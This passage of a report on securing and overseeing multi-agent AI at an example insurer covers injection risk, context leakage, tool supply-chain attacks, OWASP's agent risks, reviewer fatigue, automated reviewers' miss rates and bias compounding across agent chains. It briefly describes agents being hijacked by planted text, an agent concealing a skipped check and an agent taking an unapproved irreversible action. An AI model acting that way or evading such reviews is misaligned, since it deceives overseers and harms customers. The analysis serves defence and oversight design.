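| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. If an agent always resists a particular trick, repeating it achieves nothing, so the formula can overstate the risk. It can also understate the risk if an attacker learns from each failure. The 1% may be unreliable too. The agencies give no success rates of their own, and they warn that many current security tests are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

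The insurer can lower the risk by limiting how many claims one customer can file, which reduces the number of attempts. It can also add a second barrier. One that stops 99% of attacks on its own would cut the success rate from 1% to 0.01%, but only if the two barriers fail independently.

Limiting the damage an attack can do helps even if the success rate stays the same. If 1% of attacks succeed, a hundred attempts produce one success on average. If every payment above $2,000 needs a person's approval, that success costs the insurer at most $2,000, unless the attacker also deceives the reviewer. Without that limit, the insurer might lose ten times as much in a single payment.

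### One person's data in another person's context

Agents can also leak information when nobody is attacking them. Suppose a pipe bursts in a block of flats and two neighbours file claims. One mentions that he was in hospital when it happened. If the same running agent handles both claims, it might tell the other neighbour in a letter that the damage spread because the man upstairs was in hospital. The explanation is helpful and accurate, but it discloses a customer's health information.

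Reid and colleagues call this context leakage and trace it partly to training. Most models learn from conversations with one user at a time, so they have little practice in keeping track of who may know what. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, which found leakage rates of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings among several people, even with explicit privacy instructions. That study first appeared in 2023, so the figure may not hold for current models. They also cite newer work by Yang and colleagues, which finds that models become much worse at withholding information as interactions grow longer, so short tests will tend to understate the problem.

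The most reliable remedy is to keep the information out of the agent's input. If the agent starts afresh for each claim and can open only that claim, it won't have one neighbour's medical details when it writes to the other. Starting afresh also limits drift. Each agent should also receive only what it may pass on. An agent that writes letters needs the decision and the reasons the insurer is willing to give, but not the investigator's notes.

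When an agent's output must include private data, the agent can use placeholders. For example, it can write a letter with a label in place of the claimant's bank account number, and separate software fills in the number after checking that the recipient may see it. The agent never handles the number, so it cannot reveal it elsewhere.

A final filter can search outgoing letters for account numbers and other customers' names. It will catch details with a recognisable form more easily than a phrase such as "your neighbour was away". Even a refusal can reveal information, because a claimant who hears that the insurer cannot discuss the flat upstairs may guess that someone there has filed a claim. The insurer should therefore test for leaks across whole claims, checking the notes and handoffs between agents as well as the final letters.

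### Tools and components from other companies

An agent often depends on software that the deploying organisation did not write. In another of the agencies' examples, a company connects a third-party scheduling component to a customer-support agent without properly reviewing its access. An attacker takes over the component and uses permissions that the system checked only at start-up. The company has not isolated its agents from one another, so the attacker moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.

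Tools also send text back to the agent, which makes them another route for prompt injection. The insurer's assessment agent might use an outside service to check whether there was a storm on the day of the damage. If the service returns a date and a wind speed in fixed fields, software can reject anything else. The insurer should trust free text from a tool no more than it trusts a claimant's email.

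Agents also choose tools by reading their descriptions, and the agencies warn that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. An attacker can exploit this, or publish a malicious tool with a name similar to a legitimate tool's. Some tools and agents also load new software while running, so what the company reviewed may differ from what it later uses.

The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with neutral descriptions in a standard format. They also suggest asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. With an approved list, the insurer would review any update to the storm service before an agent could use it. This review would also delay security fixes, so urgent ones need a faster route.

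### What the official guidance asks for

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on agentic AI on 1 May 2026, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). They want organisations to treat agents as part of their existing cyber security, with the same attention to access, monitoring and incident response as other software. They also advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

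The agencies' most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent ban, because the agencies also describe approval procedures for high-stakes actions and conclude by recommending gradual deployment that begins with clearly defined low-risk tasks. A permanent ban would rule out most of the insurer's system, which handles bank details and photographs of people's homes. The insurer could start with an agent that only checks whether a claim form is complete, and add payments much later, if at all.

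In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to individuals after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the user wanted, but the user had not explicitly approved it and the agent could not reverse it. Because a task involving a waiting list can sound low-risk, the insurer should judge risk by what the agent can change as well as by what it is asked to do.

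OWASP, an open community best known for its lists of software security risks, released a list for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, including security and AI companies, and a review board with members from NIST and the European Commission. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten risks. The insurer examples are invented.

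| Risk | At the insurer |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text in an invoice makes the intake agent try to get the claim approved |
| Tool misuse | The payment agent uses its normal payment tool to pay one claim ten times |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A thief opens customers' files with the assessment agent's key |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the storm service contains hostile instructions |
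| Unexpected code execution | An agent runs a program that arrived as an attachment |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note about a customer affects her next claim |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges a clearance from the fraud check |
| Cascading failures | One wrong storm date leads to hundreds of wrong decisions |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a clerk to approve a bad payment |
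| Rogue agents | An agent conceals that it skipped a check |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a real case for six of the ten risks, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. They do not report how often any of the risks occurs, so the insurer cannot use the list to decide how much to spend on each. The list is more useful for finding missing controls. For example, if nobody at the insurer can name the control that would stop a forged clearance, that gap is the one to address first.

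NIST is working on more detailed standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative for agents on 17 February 2026, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It also aims to spread the use of agents and strengthen American leadership in AI, whereas the six agencies emphasise caution.

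Booth and colleagues, in a paper NIST published earlier that month, mostly ask questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to protect data that become more sensitive when an agent combines them. Reid and colleagues think mature standards can already link agents to accountable owners. The two positions are compatible, because linking an agent to its owner is easier than deciding in advance what the agent should be able to do.

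Booth and colleagues propose to build on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. OAuth lets a program act for a user within set limits without the user's password. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. The insurer can ask suppliers now whether their agents support such standards. The proposed project covers agents inside an organisation but not unknown agents from outside.

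The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's forthcoming talk on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST plans to use the responses in a project that demonstrates how commercially available products can identify and authorise agents.

NIST is also planning overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including systems with several agents. However, it intends to draft them one use at a time, and the outline it circulated in January concerned predictive AI (NIST, 2026). An organisation with several agents should probably not wait for the relevant overlay before limiting their access.

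### What tighter access costs

Automatic checks add little delay. If each claim triggers 20 of them and each takes a twentieth of a second, they add one second per claim. Restricting agents' access is a bigger drawback because it prevents some useful work. With access to only one claim at a time, the assessment agent can't detect that six houses in the same street reported the same leak. The payment agent can no longer read the shared file, so it can't work out why a bank account is in a different name from the policy.

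People have to do some of that work instead. If the limits block 3% of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims and each blocked claim takes an employee ten minutes, employees spend five hours a day on them. The extra work will tempt them to give the agents broad access again, and they may forget to remove it afterwards.

An agent that does not know its limits also wastes effort trying to get past them, as Voroshilov's experiment with client emails showed. The purpose statement should therefore tell each agent what it cannot open and where to send a claim that needs more access. A person or a fixed rule can then grant it for that claim alone.

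The insurer can use the blocked claims to decide which limits to relax. If a clerk approves nearly all payments to accounts in a different name after looking at a marriage certificate, the insurer could have the clerk record the name change in a fixed field that the payment agent can read, while still denying the agent access to the shared file. For the street with six leaks, a separate program could compare addresses and dates across claims and alert an investigator, without giving any agent access to all the files.

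## Human oversight that can catch errors

Access limits stop an agent from doing things it should never do, but they don't ensure that a permitted action is right. The insurer relies on people to judge decisions such as whether it owes a claimant $20,000. Studies from 2026 suggest that people miss many of the errors that approval procedures rely on them to catch.

### When a person looks at the work

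A person can approve an action before it happens, supervise an agent while it works, or review what it has done. The appropriate form of oversight depends on how the insurer has rated the action.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | Actions it suits | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agent waits until she agrees | Serious harm if wrong, or hard to undo | Refusals and payments above $2,000 |
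| Supervision | She watches and can interrupt | Limited harm, with time to step in before the action is final | Small payments waiting in the evening queue |
| Review afterwards | She checks a sample of finished work | Little harm, or easy to correct | Claim records and requests for invoices |

Supervision only works if there is a delay between the action and the harm. The insurer's small payments wait until evening, so a clerk has hours to cancel one. If they went out immediately, she could only review them afterwards.

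People who use agents a lot tend to move from approving each step to supervising the work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data from Anthropic's coding agent, which showed that experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. People can therefore approve fewer steps without reducing oversight, provided they can see the work as it happens.

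### Why reviewers stop looking

If 2% of the proposals that reach a reviewer are wrong and she handles 60 a day, about one a day contains an error. She could approve all 60 without opening an invoice and be right about 59 times, and she probably wouldn't hear about the mistake for weeks.

This encourages automation bias, which MDDI describes as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably. Fatigue adds to it. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests wear down scrutiny until reviewers approve by reflex, and that reviewers may eventually lose the skills to judge the work. For example, a claims handler who only approves proposals no longer practises deciding what a policy covers.

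Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some decisions for people. The insurer could withhold the agents' proposal from its handlers on one claim in twenty. This would keep the handlers in practice and show how often they disagree with the agents.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a decline in scrutiny among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

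Yu and colleagues think habit explains the fall in scrutiny better than earned trust, since reviewers with good reason to trust an agent would still inspect its work just as closely. That argument is weak, because it is also sensible to inspect less when an agent makes fewer mistakes, and they didn't measure whether the agents' code had improved. The typical wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so growing workload may be part of the explanation. The study is good evidence that scrutiny fell, but it can't show that the fall went too far.

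People can also check one part of an agent's work carefully but not another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, a claims handler might read every assessment closely and still approve a change of bank details without checking it.

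Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how much each person used agents. The survey data are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but the results give little reason to expect that a training course on AI risks would fix careless approval.

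### What approval rates can and can't show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that anyone was careless. Anthropic says that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. If the insurer's agents send 150 proposals for approval and 3 are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 147, or 98%, while a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. On any given day, chance could account for that difference.

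*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that a run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work rather than trust. If the insurer's software learned from past approvals which payments no longer needed a reviewer, it might exempt the kinds of payment that reviewers had approved only because they were tired.

An organisation needs to test reviewers with known errors to tell which ones are careful. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

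The 13.6% is a poor estimate of what the insurer's reviewers would catch. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it compared them with. Deciding on a one-line command takes seconds, whereas a claims reviewer may spend minutes on a file. The drop over a session is still a good reason to measure how much the insurer's reviewers catch.

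The same users who accepted 97% of single requests rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The plans may have had more problems, but a plan also gives a person more to evaluate. The insurer should probably ask for one decision on a whole claim rather than a separate approval for each step.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request displayed a command without showing what it would do to the files.

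### What the reviewer needs to see

A request can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

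Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests on one of four screens. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's rules and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
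| The same facts, with one statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from the combined statement could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. Even on the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the bad requests. They may do worse at work, where perhaps one request in fifty is bad instead of one in two and they have less reason to be suspicious.

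For a large payment, the insurer's screen could show the message "This pays $20,000 to an account added this morning, for damage that nobody has inspected," with links to the invoice, the policy clause and the request to change the account. The software should build this message from its own records, as Hossain and colleagues' system does, because an agent that has misunderstood the claim will also describe it wrongly.

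The insurer should also settle as much as it can in advance, though standing rules may block less than case-by-case decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that tried seven things nobody had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these. Another group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked only about 40%.

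Those rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" 81% of the time and then usually said yes. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since many people would be happy for an assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. The comparison is also imperfect, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group that wrote rules. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision until someone is busy. If the insurer never wants to pay into a new account without phoning the customer first, it should make the call a fixed requirement rather than leave the decision to the reviewer.

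### How many reviewers the insurer needs

Suppose 150 of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims need approval and each takes six minutes to review properly. One reviewer can handle 60 in six working hours. The insurer needs 150 ÷ 60 = 2.5 reviewers, so it has to employ three. They can handle 180 claims a day, but if one is ill, the other two can handle only 120, and 30 claims wait until the next day.

A storm could double the volume overnight. The insurer would then have 300 claims a day to approve and need five reviewers. With only three, one of two things happens:

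- They keep to six minutes per claim. The queue grows by 120 a day and reaches 600 by the end of a five-day week, which is more than three days' work for all three.
- They clear the queue every day, which leaves 3.6 minutes per claim.

The shorter reviews are harder for a manager to notice, because every claimant gets a prompt answer and the queue looks normal. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When the work exceeds it, the organisation has to accept delays, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The insurer could also reduce the number of claims that need approval, but the system's owner should base that decision on the ratings, not on the backlog.

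The six-minute figure is also an assumption, which the insurer can check by timing reviewers who have no queue and whose answers turn out to be right.

### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

The insurer can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Over a month, it adds 40 claims with known errors to the approval queue, and software blocks their payment. The errors are misread amounts, overlooked policy exclusions and omitted earlier claims. Reid and colleagues also suggest reusing real near misses.

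Suppose the reviewers catch 28 of the 40 planted errors, or 70%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from about 55% to 82%. If 3 of the 150 daily proposals are wrong, the reviewers would miss about one a day, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.4. If the insurer planted 160 errors and the reviewers caught the same share, the interval would narrow to about 62–77%.

The result affects which payments are worth reviewing. The earlier calculation assumed that a review costs $20 and catches half of the errors, so reviewing was worthwhile for payments above $2,000. If reviewers catch 70%, the threshold falls to about $1,430. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would rise to about $7,350.

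Reid and colleagues recommend comparing how many errors people catch when they have plenty of time with how many they catch under a normal workload. If the insurer's reviewers find 36 of the 40 errors when unhurried and 28 in a normal week, eight of the 12 misses that week are probably due to the workload. Catching the other four may require a better screen or more training.

Planted errors are one of several measures Reid and colleagues suggest tracking. The warning signs and responses below are examples for the insurer.

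| Measure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the oldest claim in the queue | More than one working day | Add reviewers or slow the agents down |
| Time per decision | The median falls well below six minutes | Lower the daily load, unless the claims have become simpler |
| Share of proposals overridden | A steady fall | Have a second person redo a sample without seeing the first decision |
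| Planted errors caught | A clear drop from the previous result | Shorten shifts, rotate reviewers and improve the screen |

A falling override rate could mean that the agents have improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking. If the reviewers still catch as many planted errors as before, the agents have probably improved. Yu and colleagues also propose having someone else check the work of any reviewer with a long unbroken run of approvals.

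If the catch rate stays low after all this, the insurer should stop treating approval as a safeguard. It could lower the amounts the agents may propose, or return the riskiest claims to people to assess from the start.

### Following one claim through several agents

When several agents work together, a reviewer may have all the documents and still not understand how the system reached its proposal. In the burst pipe claim, the intake agent handled the email about the damp wall, the assessment agent interpreted the clause on gradual damage, and the fraud check looked at earlier claims. Reid and colleagues point out that no single record holds the whole chain of reasoning.

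In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of software developers rated keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents as very or extremely demanding, yet only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. A combined statement may not be enough to catch errors. When a violation depended on several linked steps, Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the statement and the same number with the plain log.

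Reid and colleagues describe several aids, including a summary of each handoff, written for the reviewer in fixed fields. It lists which agent passed the task to which, what the first agent asked for and what it relied on. The summary lets a person follow the work of four agents in a few lines, while the claim record already holds the facts that the next agent needs.

Another aid to oversight is a map of who told what to whom, with an arrow for each message and each shared file. If two agents repeat the intake agent's false note that the damage was inspected, the reviewer can trace both claims back to that note and see that no arrow connects it to an inspector.

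The software should draw the map from its log of what each agent read and sent. Agents also write out their reasoning as they work. Reid and colleagues consider this reasoning worth reading, but warn that it doesn't always match the strategy the model acts on.

The insurer can test whether these aids work by asking reviewers to reconstruct finished cases. It gives a reviewer the summaries and the map for a claim and asks her what happened, what evidence it was based on, and where someone could have stepped in. It then checks her account against the log and records how many handoffs she missed, how long she took and how confident she was.

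Reviewers' confidence matters because an aid can increase it without making them right. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also increased their false confidence. A reviewer who is confidently wrong about a case is more worrying than one who admits that she can't follow it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

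The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight covers only high-risk systems and is among the duties that the EU has postponed. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

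As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

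Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. It also sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch, so a company could meet every point on paper with reviewers who miss most mistakes. The requirement to be aware of automation bias is also modest, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems were no more careful than those who didn't.

The insurer's home claims probably fall outside the high-risk class, but the list is still a useful check. For example, a reviewer who has an "approve" button but no way to send a claim back can't override anything.

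### Automated reviewers and their error rates

Software can also review an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow harmless actions such as reading a file. A separate model screens riskier actions quickly, then reasons more carefully about any it flags. When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to a person.

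Published error rates vary enormously with the kind of test.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, the same ones the paid testers saw | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted | 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous situations | 81% |

Anthropic ran or commissioned the tests behind the first two figures. The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could be between 9% and 30%. In most of those misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The 81% comes from an independent test that Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. In that test, the fixed rules let edits to project files through, so many risky changes never reached the reviewing model. The summary gives Anthropic's older 93%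 approval figure, so the test probably used an early version.

The software wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, it would still wrongly block 40 actions a day if the insurer's agents took ten checked actions per claim.

An automated reviewer can share the flaws of the agents it checks, especially if it runs on the same model. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the reviewing model reads, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something.

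Auto mode also checks work that one agent delegates to another, both when the task goes out and when the result comes back. The instruction looks to the receiving agent like an order from the user, so once the task is under way, it is much harder to tell whether the user wanted it.

People and software can miss the same things too. In Anthropic's trial, the testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the software blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The insurer can check for this by running its 40 planted errors through the automated reviewer. If the software catches most of the 12 that people missed, using both is worthwhile.

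### Whether a person should still approve

Some people think human approval has become a formality, because agents act faster than anyone can read, and that automated limits should replace it. Anthropic moved in this direction in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, it reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, so this is weaker evidence than the trial with planted commands.

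A person can approve an excessive action even after software has flagged it. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed each action and referred all seven excessive ones to the users, who approved 46% of them.

The case for human oversight rests on responsibility as well as accuracy. An agent can't be held responsible for its decisions, so a claimant whose insurer refuses to pay for a ruined kitchen needs a person who can review the case and change the outcome. Article 14 likewise requires that people be able to override the system, and IMDA wants organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight still works.

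The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different decisions in mind. Anthropic's trial concerned commands that developers see in large numbers and judge in seconds, while people who insist on human review are usually thinking of a few important decisions, such as refusing a claim. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* points out that a 17% miss rate lets through roughly one dangerous action in six.

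A reviewer's signature alone doesn't provide accountability. A reviewer who has only seconds to check each claim and catches 5% of errors takes the blame for decisions she doesn't control. It would be more honest to process those claims within automated limits and hold the system's owner responsible for the limits.

The people who decide refusals and large payments need the authority to say no and enough time to read the file. If volume grows beyond what they can review properly, the agents should wait.

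## Measuring and reducing bias across several agents

A reviewer sees one claim at a time, so she can catch a wrong amount but not a pattern across hundreds of claims. If the insurer refuses 10% of claims from one group of customers and 25% from another, each refusal may look reasonable on its own. Someone has to compare the groups' refusal rates to notice the difference.

Bias here means an unjustified difference between groups in outcome or treatment. The outcome is whether the insurer pays and how much. Treatment covers everything before that, such as how long a claimant waits, how many extra documents she has to send and whether the fraud check refers her to an investigator.

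Some differences in refusal rates between groups are justified. If one group's claims more often concern slow leaks, which the policy excludes, the insurer will refuse more of them. But it is bias if the intake agent loses details from letters in imperfect English and the assessment agent then refuses those claims.

### Measuring a gap between groups

| Measure | What should match between groups |
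|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all claims that the insurer pays |
| Four-fifths ratio | The same share, but only roughly: the lower rate divided by the higher should be at least 0.8 |
| Equalised odds | The share of valid claims that the insurer pays, and the share of invalid claims that it pays |
| Precision parity | The share of paid claims that were valid |

The four-fifths ratio is an American rule of thumb for employment selection. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to examine a selection method, but the ratio doesn't prove that a method is discriminatory or fair. The insurer can use the rule as a rough warning sign for home-insurance claims, although it wasn't written for them.

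*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) measures equalised odds by adding two differences between groups. Suppose the insurer pays 95% of valid claims from one group and 90% from the other, a difference of 0.05. It also pays 4% of the first group's invalid claims and 6% of the second's, a difference of 0.02. The total gap is 0.07.

This measure requires knowing which claims were valid. The insurer can't determine that from the agents' own decisions, so it needs people to assess a sample of paid and refused claims without seeing what the agents decided.

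### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the insurer receives 100 claims from each of two groups, and the policy covers 90 of group A's claims and 70 of group B's. A perfect assessor satisfies equalised odds because it pays every valid claim and no invalid claim in either group. But it pays 90% of group A's claims and 70% of group B's, so it fails demographic parity, and the ratio of 0.78 falls below four-fifths. To make the rates equal, the insurer would have to refuse valid claims from group A or pay invalid claims from group B.

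The conflict arises whenever the groups differ in their share of valid claims. Let *t* be the share of valid claims that the insurer pays, *f* the share of invalid claims that it pays, and *v* the share of a group's claims that are valid. The insurer then pays *tv* + *f*(1 − *v*) of the group's claims. If *t* and *f* are the same for groups A and B, their payment rates differ by (*t* − *f*)(*v*ᴀ − *v*ʙ). The difference is zero only if both groups have the same share of valid claims, or if *t* equals *f*, which means the insurer is as likely to pay an invalid claim as a valid one.

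A less accurate assessor can produce a better ratio than a perfect one. If it approves 95% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones, the insurer pays 86.5% of group A's claims and 69.5% of group B's, giving a ratio of 0.803, just above the threshold.

For insurance claims, equalised odds is probably the best main measure, because the policy determines whether each claim should be paid, though the answer is sometimes disputed. In recruitment, nobody finds out how rejected applicants would have performed, so selection rates get more attention. The organisation should choose its measure before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick one that it passes.

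### Why testing each agent is not enough

Suppose each of the insurer's four agents passes group B's claims at 0.93 times the rate for group A. A claim passes a stage if the agent does not refuse it, refer it or make a request that the claimant gives up on.

| Stage | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 98.0% | 91.1% | 0.93 |
| Assessment | 90.0% | 83.7% | 0.93 |
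| Fraud check | 97.0% | 90.2% | 0.93 |
| Payment | 99.0% | 92.1% | 0.93 |
| All four | 84.7% | 63.4% | 0.75 |

Each of the four agents passes group B's claims at about 0.93 times the rate for group A, well above the 0.8 threshold. These ratios multiply across the stages, so the ratio for the whole system is about 0.75 (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93), which is below the threshold. Of 1,000 claims from each group, 847 from group A get through and only 634 from group B. To keep the system at 0.8, each of four equal stages would need a ratio of about 0.946.

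Unlike the earlier calculation of errors along a chain, this one doesn't require the stages to be independent, as long as each stage's rate counts only the claims that reached it. If the insurer tests every agent separately on the same fixed set of claims, it can't multiply the resulting rates, because some claims that fail at one stage might also have failed at the next.

A good overall ratio can also hide a bad stage. A fraud check with a ratio of 0.85 and an assessment agent with a ratio of 1.12 give a combined ratio of 0.95, but customers in group B still face too many investigations.

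### Whether discussion between agents adds bias

The ratios at each stage multiply even if no agent influences another. Agents also tend to conform to one another, so their discussions could strengthen a bias or correct it.

Madigan and colleagues, most of whom work for Visa, tested this on financial decisions. They assembled 20 groups of three different models. The groups used profiles that stated each person's sex to predict either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a bank customer was a high credit risk. The models discussed each profile until they agreed, for up to five rounds. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy of predictions for men and for women in three of the groups that predicted income.

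| Models | Gap for each model alone | Gap after discussion, in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

Discussion between agents usually reduced bias a little. The median group of agents had an accuracy gap 3% smaller than a model working alone for income and 8% smaller for credit risk, and the equalised-odds gap shrank by more than a quarter. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the equalised-odds gap grew by at least 41%, and in the most extreme cases for income, the precision gap grew about tenfold.

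Those extremes are less alarming than they sound, because a gap that grows from half a percentage point to five has grown tenfold. There were at most 72 comparisons for income, so the top 1% is a single case. The income test had only 488 people, so the rise from about 11 to 13 points in the first group reflects the results of roughly ten people or fewer. Some of what Madigan and colleagues call unpredictable may therefore be chance. They are still right that an organisation should measure bias in the assembled system, since the single-model figures did not show which groups would get worse.

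### Preferences that harden along a chain

The insurer's agents work in sequence and don't debate. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) used 70 scenarios to study chains of agents. In each scenario, three people needed to be prioritised, for example for a kidney. They differed in age, gender and race but were otherwise nearly identical. Each agent read the earlier agents' reasoning before dividing its preference among the three people.

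Li, Gao and Wang scored each division from 0 (an even split) to 1 (complete certainty). They tested eight models, all older ones, with four identical agents in a row. The score rose between the first agent and the last for seven of the models, for example from 0.077 to 0.109 for GPT-4o. It fell from 0.149 to 0.119 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

For three people, the paper's formula amounts to the largest share minus the smallest, so a split of 60/20/20 should score 0.4 and 70/20/10 should score 0.6. The printed example instead gives 0.267 and 0.400, which come from a differently scaled formula in the appendix. The score rises by half in both versions, so the slip doesn't affect how fast the scores grow, but it makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

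A more serious problem is that the score counts every preference as bias, including justified ones. In one kidney scenario the patients were 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents favoured the 50-year-old because he would probably benefit for longer. Many doctors would defend that choice, but the formula gives a bias score that rises from 0.7 to 0.9 along the chain. The prompts also told the agents to take age, race and gender into account, which no insurer should do. The study is good evidence that preferences grow stronger from agent to agent, but weaker evidence that unjustified preferences arise in ordinary use.

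One remark can be enough to start the process. In a scenario about work visas, a Gemini model divided its preference 40/30/30 among applicants aged 40, 60 and 90. After Li, Gao and Wang added a sentence saying that innovations often come from young people, the first agent moved to 60/30/10 and the next to 70/20/10. This was a single scenario, but the insurer's shared file could easily contain a similar remark, such as a note that claims from a certain street are often inflated.

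### Competition, shared reading and assigned identities

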